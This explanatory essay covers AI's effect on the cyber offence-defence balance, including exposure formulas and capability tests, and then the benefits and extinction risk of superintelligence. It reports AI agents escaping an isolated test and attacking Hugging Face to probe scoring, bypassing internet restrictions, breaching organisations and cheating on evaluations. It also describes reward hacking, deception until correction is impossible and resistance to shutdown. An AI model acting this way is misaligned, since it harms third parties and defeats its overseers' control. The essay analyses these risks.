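"Offence-defence balance" usually means how easy it is to attack compared with defending. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use it for the damage attacks do or the temptation to launch them. It argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the aim is to move it towards defence either way. Looking at each side's separate advantages is a better way to work out how to do that.

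Attackers need only one way in. Suppose a company has 50 computers connected to the internet, and each has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If the company halves the risk on every computer, the chance falls only to 39%. Attackers can also fail many times with little consequence, while a single faulty patch can be costly for a bank. Patches are slow to reach users, so publishing one can even help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

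Defenders usually have the source code of their own products, which makes flaws easier to find. They lose this advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read the code too, and the advantage may be shrinking elsewhere. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how OpenAI's newest model found a flaw in an up-to-date mobile device by working backwards from the finished software. Irregular, a security company that tests frontier models, did this work with OpenAI.

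Defenders' second advantage is early access, because a laboratory can give a new model to software companies before releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Repairs also last. When users install a patch, they remove that flaw for every attacker, including those who had not found it yet. If defenders remove old flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, attackers will eventually run short of flaws to exploit.

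### What happens when both sides invest more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. For software flaws, it finds that extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their model counts zero-days, flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Let N be the total number of flaws in the defenders' systems. Measure the attackers' effort A and the defenders' effort D by the number of flaws each would expect to find. The expected number of zero-days is then

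min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first part is the number of flaws the attackers find, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defenders miss. The results below are for 1,000 flaws and equal effort on both sides.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defenders miss | Zero-days attackers hold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 90 |
| 300 | 70% | 210 |
| 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 700 | 30% | 210 |
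| 900 | 10% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use most of what they discover. If both find nearly all of them, defenders know about almost every flaw the attackers hold. The number of zero-days, the flaws known only to attackers, peaks when each side finds half. If AI multiplies both sides' efforts, the effect depends on where they start. With 1,000 flaws in total, defenders become less safe as the number each side finds rises from 100 to 500, and safer as it rises from 500 to 900.

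The result depends on the number of flaws being finite. Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast it with missile defence, where some interceptors always miss and a ship probably cannot launch enough of them to form a solid wall. If both sides fire ten times as many missiles, about ten times as many get through. Scams may be closer to missiles than to software, because a bank cannot permanently fix its customers' vulnerability to deception. The theory gives no reason to expect that more AI on both sides would eventually end romance fraud. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing and other attacks on people for later work.

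Pachocki's argument extends to pathogens, but biology is another hard case because a defender with the better model could still lose. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that even a very good protein-prediction model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one.

The cyberattack model assumes that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. Linux maintainers complain that people running the same AI tools keep reporting the same flaws, which is some evidence of this overlap. But a stronger AI model can find flaws that its predecessor missed, so defenders with an older model gain less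 from the overlap.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, which is its least realistic assumption. In Project Glasswing's open-source scans, maintainers had patched fewer than one in eight of the findings reported to them. Suppose each side finds 500 of the 1,000 flaws, but the defenders repair only one in eight of theirs. They then remove about 62 flaws instead of 500, and the attackers can use about 469 of the flaws they found instead of 250.

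*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the theory helps defenders only if companies invest in defence. If a company makes no defensive effort, attackers can use everything they find. Small organisations with old systems may stay in that position however good the best defensive AI becomes.

### The value of a head start

The theory leaves out time, which is what early access gives defenders. A simple calculation shows how much that time is worth.

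Suppose a new model finds V flaws, and the defenders get it h weeks before attackers have anything comparable. They patch r flaws a week. When the head start ends, V − rh flaws are still open, and the defenders need another (V − rh)/r weeks to patch them. Because the number falls steadily to zero, the average number open during that period is half the starting number. Multiplying the average by the number of weeks gives the exposure:

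(V − rh)² / 2r.

The unit of exposure is the flaw-week, which is one flaw open to attackers for one week. Exposure is zero if the defenders finish by the time the head start ends, which happens when rh is at least V.

| Case | Flaws (V) | Patched a week (r) | Head start in weeks (h) | Still open when it ends | Exposure in flaw-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head start | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
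| Eight weeks | 1,000 | 50 | 8 | 600 | 3,600 |
| Head start doubled | 1,000 | 50 | 16 | 200 | 400 |
| Patching doubled | 1,000 | 100 | 8 | 200 | 200 |

Doubling either the defenders' head start or their patching rate leaves 200 flaws open when attackers catch up. Faster patching is better because defenders clear those 200 in two weeks instead of four.

The calculation assumes that defenders know all V flaws on the first day, patch at a constant rate and never introduce new flaws. It also assumes that attackers know none of the flaws during the head start and all of them the moment it ends. In reality, attackers would have found some earlier and would take time to find the others. The calculation also treats all flaws as equally dangerous, so defenders who patch the worst ones first would do better than calculated, provided their severity ratings are right.

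The formula also assumes that users install each patch immediately. If installation takes d weeks, the first d weeks of the head start protect nobody, and h − d replaces h. One estimate put this delay at more than 40 days for a critical flaw at the largest American companies. With a delay of six weeks, an eight-week head start gives only two weeks of protection, and the exposure rises from 3,600 flaw-weeks to 8,100.

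An exposed flaw also does not always lead to damage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* notes that there are more vulnerabilities than attackers have the capacity to exploit. While that is true, fixing a few hundred may prevent few attacks, because attackers can switch to others. AI agents could change this by doing work that used to require skilled people, which would make attackers more likely to exploit an open flaw in a small company's network.

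### When better models find more flaws

V is the number of flaws the new model can find, which may be far smaller than the number that exist. A flaw is harmless until someone can find it. When a better model can find more flaws, V rises, and old software becomes more dangerous even though its code has not changed.

If the number of flaws (V) doubles to 2,000 while defenders still patch 50 a week (r) and have an eight-week head start (h), 1,600 flaws remain open when the head start ends, and exposure rises about sevenfold, from 3,600 to 25,600 flaw-weeks. If the model also doubles the patching rate, exposure is still 7,200 flaw-weeks, twice the original. Defenders would have to patch about 129 flaws a week, 2.6 times their original rate, to return to 3,600.

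The time between models also affects whether defenders can keep up. Suppose a new model arrives every 16 weeks, each makes another 1,000 flaws findable, and defenders patch 50 a week. They patch 800 before the next model arrives, so the backlog grows by 200 each time and reaches 1,000 after five models. With 20 weeks between models, they would have just enough time to patch all 1,000.

Faster frontier research therefore helps defenders if it lengthens their head start or speeds up repairs by enough to make up for the extra flaws. It can harm them if rivals match the faster pace, because the head start then stays the same length while findable flaws accumulate more quickly. Pachocki's argument is strongest for models that write patches maintainers can accept without rework, and weakest for models that mainly find and exploit more flaws.

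### How fast attack skills are growing

AISI measures progress by the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the length of tasks the best models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Task length grows almost sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with nearly threefold at the older one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

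The exact rate is uncertain. AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure the limits of the models' ability. AISI also limits how much text each model can process, which keeps the results comparable but understates what recent models can do. But AISI reports that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could make some scores too high. Results from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on general software work, imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months. Since the two organisations use different tasks, their agreement is good evidence of rapid growth.

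AISI also tests models on complete simulated attacks, using networks it calls cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts.

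These networks had no defenders, and the models started with access already gained. The lack of defenders makes a big difference in a long attack. If each of 32 steps had a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be 81%. Detection reverses the attackers' usual advantage, because a single mistake at any step can expose them. Defenders would still have to pick that alarm out of hundreds of false ones and respond in time. AISI is adding active defences to its tests, which should make the results more informative.

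### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026), it is the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI sets these thresholds and decides when a model has crossed one, but the designation is still significant because a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate a product's danger when doing so obliges it to restrict access.

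Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which use real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws, provide outside evidence for the increase. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, and Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

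Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. This increases V in the exposure calculation. Defenders who had fixed every vulnerability Sol could find would still have had these left to fix.

OpenAI's own experts got a more worrying result on hardened systems. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra discovered unknown flaws in an operating system and within 12 hours developed a working exploit against its hardened kernel. The exploit was "local", so an attacker would already need some access to the machine. This requirement and differences between the two sets of tests may explain why Irregular saw no such success. Together, the results suggest that hardening still usually works against outsiders but gives less protection once an attacker has some access.

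Evasion hardly improved in Irregular's tests, where Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, while scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if evasion stays harder for AI than breaking in, money spent on detecting intruders could protect defenders against more capable models for longer than trying to patch every flaw.

### How long the head start lasts

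Open-weight models limit how long the head start can last, because attackers can run them privately and remove their safeguards. AISI estimates that these models now trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on individual cyber tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the simulated networks.

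GLM-5.2 is also cheaper to run, at an estimated $46 for a long attempt at one of the simulated attacks, compared with roughly $85 for either Claude model. AISI did not try to maximise the performance of the open-weight models, so the true performance gap may be slightly smaller.

If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this sort of prediction because the April models improved unusually quickly, and open-weight developers may not repeat that jump after the same delay. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models.

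Four to seven months is about 17 to 30 weeks, much longer than the eight weeks in the calculation. But some defenders don't get a new model as soon as its developer finishes it. Attackers also don't all wait for an open-weight copy, since some may get round the safeguards on closed models, and a government with enough computing power may train its own.

For Glasswing's open-source projects, the backlog matters more than the exact length of the gap. In early November they had 4,458 reported flaws still unpatched, and maintainers had been patching about 23 a week. The formula gives an exposure of about 360,000 flaw-weeks for a 17-week head start and about 309,000 for a 30-week one, a reduction of only 14%. Doubling the patching rate would reduce the 30-week figure by two-thirds. These rough numbers suggest that early access helps much less without enough people to fix the flaws.

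Early access also reaches only the organisations that a laboratory chooses. Admitting more organisations gives more defenders time to prepare, but it also makes a criminal more likely to get access through a careless partner. A small hospital with no staff to use the model benefits more if its software suppliers have access and send it patches that install automatically.

### Attacks by criminals and states

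Criminals and states already use AI agents in attacks. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and demand money. In November, it described a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions. The attackers broke into a few of their targets. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

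Anthropic could study these attacks because the attackers were using its service. Nobody has comparable records for attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines, so the number of known cases is a minimum. In a prominent case in 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, with no criminal or state involved.

How much AI helps the most advanced attackers is disputed. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that automation changes state-sponsored operations least, because these have specific goals and depend on creativity and deception. An AI agent adds uncertainty to an already uncertain operation, and human supervision removes much of the agent's speed. The 2025 spying campaign partly fits this view, since it tried many targets, succeeded with few and kept people involved.

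Newer models may weaken the argument. Irregular also tests long operations in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover from its own failures. Astra's average success rate on these was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. But the operations are simulated, so the results cannot show whether a spy agency would trust an agent with a real operation that had to stay secret.

So far, real attacks have risen less clearly than test scores. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers used did not grow in the first half of 2026. This is mildly reassuring, but the figures may miss some successful attacks because attackers try to avoid detection, and the strongest models were only a few months old at the time.

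### Accelerating defence

Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, warns in *The End-State Fallacy* against planning for the present as if the long run had already arrived. He sees a real possibility that AI will one day check every line of code continuously and repair flaws faster than attackers can use them. But he believes AI is currently increasing attackers' capabilities faster than defenders' capacity, and that the next few years will not resemble that end state. Garfinkel and Dafoe derived the same pattern from their model, with attackers gaining first and defenders later.

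Lahav proposes Differential Defensive Cyber Acceleration, a form of differential technology development that would speed up defence relative to attack. Irregular works on AI security and could benefit from more spending on it, but the proposal addresses a weakness in Pachocki's argument. A stronger general model does not by itself favour defenders, so somebody has to make sure they gain more from it than attackers do.

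The exposure formula can help judge which projects would do this. Paying maintainers and automating the tests that companies run before installing an update would raise r and barely help attackers. Giving the makers of widely used software early access would raise h for all their customers. A better tool for finding flaws raises V, so it is safest when used by organisations that can fix their own code quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox. A tool that builds complete exploits helps defenders prove which flaws are serious, but it would help attackers more if it leaked.

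Slowing down training could also help defenders, provided that patching continued and rivals slowed down too. In the example with a new model every 16 weeks, one extra month would let defenders repair another 200 flaws, enough to clear the backlog from one model. If only one laboratory slowed down, its rivals' new models would still make more flaws findable, and defenders who relied on the slower laboratory's models would lose part of their head start.

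## The expected benefits of superintelligence and the risk of building it

Better cyber defence is a small part of what supporters hope to get from superintelligence. They mainly expect it to do research much faster than people can, which would speed up medicine, engineering and economic growth. The possible harm is also far larger than in fraud or computer security, because some failures would kill everyone and so could never be corrected.

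### How ASI would produce its benefits

Raising and educating a scientist takes more than twenty years, whereas a laboratory could copy an AI scientist in minutes and run as many copies as its computers could handle. The economist Charles Jones (2023) writes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that once machines can produce ideas, the number and quality of human researchers may no longer limit growth.

Progress would be fastest if AI also did the research that produces better AI. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a joint paper published in September 2026 by 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. The researchers argue that each AI system would help build a better successor, so years of technical progress might take months, and they call this an intelligence explosion. They think that within two years AI could do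 most of the complex AI research projects that now take people months.

The largest benefit would probably be medical. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects ASI to find cures for all diseases and ways to reverse ageing, for instance by regrowing the brain cells that Alzheimer's disease destroys. About 170,000 people die every day, so getting these treatments even slightly sooner would save many lives.

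Research is only part of the work, however. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. If the laboratory work on a drug takes four years and the trials take eight, an AI that did the laboratory work instantly would shorten the process by only a third. ASI might choose drugs that rarely fail their trials, but people would still have to take them for years before anyone knew the long-term effects. New materials have a similar problem, since somebody has to build the factories to make them.

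### The evidence on research and growth

The clearest signs of faster research come from AI companies' own work. At Anthropic, AI wrote less than 10% of the code that developers accepted in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development tasks that AI completed with only human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. These are Anthropic's own measurements of how it divides its work, and they don't show how much faster it makes discoveries. If programmers spend 40% of their time writing code, an AI that wrote it all instantly would make them only 1.7 times as fast. Code is also unusually easy to automate because a program can test it in seconds.

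Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise economic growth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied three estimates: the share of tasks AI could affect (about 20%), the share of those that firms would profit from automating within the decade (about 23%), and the resulting saving on the cost of those tasks (about 14.4%).

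Jones uses growth of 10% a year to illustrate what very powerful AI might achieve. Over ten years, this would make people about 2.7 times as rich. Acemoglu estimated the effect of tools like those of 2024 on existing tasks and left out AI that invents new technologies, so the two figures aren't rival forecasts of ASI. By his method, if AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, the gain would be 25%, and the rest of a 2.7-fold increase would have to come from new inventions.

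### Routes to disaster

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than by writing in goals directly, so a system may learn to pursue something that merely tends to accompany high scores. For example, a programming model rewarded for passing tests might learn to get round the tests instead of writing software that works. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but a much more capable one might recognise that people would correct it if they noticed the problem, and behave well until they could no longer correct it. Even without being hostile, it would have reason to gain money and computers and to avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any ambitious goal.

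People could also lose control gradually. Companies and armies might hand one decision after another to AI because their competitors had done so, until nobody understood the systems well enough to take the decisions back. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta and one of the 22 researchers, told the Wall Street Journal that people alone can no longer monitor AI agents well enough, so developers need AI to do it. 정 reports the researchers' warning that losing control could, in the most extreme case, lead to human extinction.

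Someone who wanted to kill a great many people could misuse even a perfectly obedient system. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) asked AI leaders in private what worried them most, and almost all named an engineered pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. Axios considers this plausible but not likely.

An obedient ASI could also give a few people lasting power over everyone else. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but a government or company with ASI might not need them. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts placed centralised power, along with weapons and cyberattacks, among the five most severe harms they expected from AI over the next five years. The experts took part in a Delphi study, giving their estimates over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026)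 lists 272 participants, who had all worked on AI risk. Most came from universities and other research organisations, and only nine came from frontier AI companies.

Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. If governments allowed only one heavily guarded project to build ASI, criminals would find ASI harder to misuse, but whoever ran the project would have no rival.

### Agents that acted without authorisation

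In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' cyber skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR's investigation of the case, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

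Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got past internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped that training run and paused most other work in which its most capable models use tools.

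These cases are good evidence that agents can break rules while pursuing the task they were given, and that large numbers of them can cooperate in doing so. They also show that leading laboratories can't yet reliably contain their own systems. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to identify its agents as the likely attackers.

These accounts are much weaker evidence about what ASI would do. The agents were taking hacking tests, so breaking into computers was close to their assigned task, and some of the barriers were faulty. There is no sign in the accounts that the agents had a lasting goal of their own, and people were able to stop them. Better barriers might have prevented most of the harm, but ASI would be better than any human expert at finding weaknesses in those barriers.

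Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as saying that the risk from present models is low. Yet he puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. His estimate therefore depends on what AI might become, and the incidents of 2026 can only partly support it.

### Jones's rule for when to stop

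Jones asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. Suppose that it raises consumption per person at a rate g a year and carries an extinction risk of d a year. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−dT). Let u(c) be the well-being a person gets from consumption c, with death counting as zero. The best choice of T gives the highest value of

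e^(−dT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Using the AI a little longer puts u(c) at risk, at an expected cost of d × u(c) a year. It also raises consumption by g × c a year, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the well-being from one more unit of consumption. The cost equals the gain when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. They should therefore use the AI until this value reaches g/d, and then stop.

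Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction a year, the ratio of growth to risk (g/d) is 10, and people should keep using the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

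How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c/c₀). This value reaches 10 when ln(c/c₀) is 4, or when consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

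If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value faster and well-being has an upper limit. The value of a year of life is 7(c/c₀) − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 11/7, or 1.57, times its starting level. People should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use at 1% risk a year | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% risk a year |
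|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 0 |

At a risk of 2% a year, g/d is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never start using the AI. The conclusion is the same for 5% growth and a 1% risk. If AI added only as much growth as Acemoglu estimated, about 0.066% a year, it would be worth using only if the yearly risk of extinction were below about 1 in 9,000.

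A small change in either number can therefore move the answer from 40 years to none, and nobody knows the right numbers. Jones calls his risk rates "completely made up" and doesn't claim that his model shows whether to stop. The model is more useful for showing how the answer depends on the assumptions. For example, two people who agree about the danger can reach opposite conclusions about building ASI if one values great wealth more.

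### What longer lives add

Jones has a second model in which people face the whole risk at once, when they first switch the AI on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for different benefits.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
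|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, because well-being is already close to its ceiling. Longer life makes a much bigger difference, because people can weigh extra years directly against the years they might lose. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on what ASI would do for medicine.

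Giving later years more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones does this, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI does lengthen lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because everyone born later would also benefit.

Both models leave out the chance to make AI safer by waiting. Houlden (2024) adds this possibility to Jones's work in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In 2025 he found an error in his code, and in the corrected version a pause is the best choice in some cases.

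### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has argued for both patience and haste. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes one of the best-known arguments for patience. It starts from the enormous number of people who could live if humanity spread to other stars. Each year of delay in spreading would prevent some of those lives, while extinction would prevent all of them. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as from a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction. Even very long delays would therefore be worthwhile if they made humanity slightly more likely to survive.

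In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people who are already alive. He compares building ASI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. Without ASI, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that ASI kills everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

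(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 97%. The 1,400 years do most of the work in this result. If ASI added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

The 97% limit assumes that the only choices are to build ASI now or never, and most of the paper is about whether to wait. A simplified version of the calculation shows how this works. Suppose the risk is P and a year of safety research removes a tenth of it. During that year, an average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying and missing what ASI offers. Waiting is worthwhile when

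0.1 × P > 0.025 × (1 − P),

which is true when P is above 20%. If the risk starts at 50%, people should wait about nine years for it to fall to 20%. If research removes half of the risk each year, they should wait a little over three years, until it is about 5%. But if research removes only 1% of the risk a year, they should launch immediately despite the 50% risk, because waiting achieves so little. The longest waits come between these extremes. Bostrom's fuller models, which also account for quality of life and people's preference for sooner benefits, usually give delays of less than ten years.

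He expects safety research to advance fastest once people can study a finished system, so he often favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He would also accept a much longer wait if other research, including work with specialised AI, produced effective treatments for ageing. If those treatments reduced age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year wait would lead to about as many deaths as a wait of less than ten years would now.

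### Consent, future generations and unknown odds

A few companies and governments could decide for everybody to take the risk of building ASI. A surgeon, by contrast, needs the patient's consent, and an operation risks only that patient's life. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He is 58 and writes that the head of Anthropic has more influence than almost anyone else over his chances of living to 65.

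Even if everyone were asked, their answers would differ. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch. In Jones's model with γ at 2, an average American should refuse a yearly extinction risk above 1.7%, while someone with half as much to spend should accept up to 4%. A rich country that blocked ASI would also be choosing for poorer people.

Public opinion currently leans towards caution. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports on a poll that Public First carried out for Politico in September 2026, with more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% thought AI was already good enough and wanted to pause development of more powerful systems, while 31% to 40% wanted to continue for the sake of significant benefits. People might have answered differently if the question had mentioned a cure for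 ageing or given a figure for the risk.

Future generations are an even bigger gap in the 97% calculation. In a note accompanying the paper on a discussion forum, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set their interests aside and that anyone choosing a date all things considered would have to include them. Their effect is easy to see. Let F be the number of years of future people's lives, for each person alive today, that extinction would destroy. Suppose humanity would otherwise survive with or without ASI. Building ASI then gives more expected years of life when

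(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F.

The highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 9% if F is 14,000, and to about 0.1% if F is 1.4 million. The disagreement between Bostrom's two papers comes mostly from this term, and no experiment can settle how much weight to give people who don't exist yet.

The yearly risk is also unknown. Someone who thinks 1% and 2% are equally likely could use roughly the average. In Jones's first model, this person should run the AI for about seven years if γ is 1 and about eleven months if γ is 2. But people might be able to learn which figure is closer to the truth before they start, and at 2% they shouldn't start at all. Research into the risk is therefore valuable even if it doesn't reduce the risk.

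Bostrom includes this possibility in a later model, where people launch ASI early if it keeps passing safety tests and wait if it fails them. He points out that the tests help only if those in charge are willing to act on the results. The tests would also have to work on a system that might behave differently when it recognised that it was being tested.

### What security tools can save

A fraud detector can't directly save more than criminals would otherwise steal. British payment fraud cost £1.28 billion in 2025, so a perfect replacement for today's detectors would save at most about £19 per person a year. Curing a common disease would be worth far more, which is why supporters of superintelligence regard better security tools as a poor substitute.

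By the same comparison, even a very small risk of extinction would cancel such savings. Jones values an American life at about $10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 340 million Americans has an expected cost of $3.4 billion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $20.9 billion, so preventing all of them would be worth about as much as avoiding a six-in-a-million chance of extinction. If faster work on general models adds more risk than that, its benefits would have to be worth more than ending all reported online fraud.

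Cyber defence can bring larger benefits than fraud detection because an attack on a hospital or power station can kill people as well as cause financial losses, but its benefit can't exceed the harm that attacks would have done. A bank can switch off a bad fraud detector the same day. Narrow security tools have almost no extinction risk to weigh against their benefits, so Jones's rule gives no reason to stop using them.

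### What AI researchers think of the risk

The research group AI Impacts has run a large survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the results published in September 2026, which come from answers given in December 2024. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

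Respondents gave a median probability of 10% that future progress in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was 18.3%. Because the question covers more than extinction, these figures can't be used directly in Jones's model as the risk that everyone dies. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

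That 51% is about 760 people, or less than 4% of those invited. Researchers who worry about extinction may have been more willing to reply, but so may optimists who think AI is unusually powerful. Portfolio also notes that staff at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the previous edition may have been biased towards alarm. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that people underestimate how sound its methods are because of misunderstandings, and that earlier descriptions of the methods may have been too brief.

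Researchers' answers also depend on the question. A different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers included an open question about their main concern. Only 3% named a threat to human existence, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. The two surveys are compatible, because a researcher could give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

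The AI Impacts respondents also disagreed on what to do. When asked what speed of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. More than four in ten gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. Malicious use was the main danger for 37.9% and economic and political effects for 28.2%, with misaligned goals third.

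This suggests that support for slowing down has grown since 2024, but the two surveys used different questions and different samples. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 respondents at random, the margin of error would be almost ten percentage points. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that more of the Cybernews respondents expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good (48.5%) than bad (29.1%).

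### When ASI might arrive

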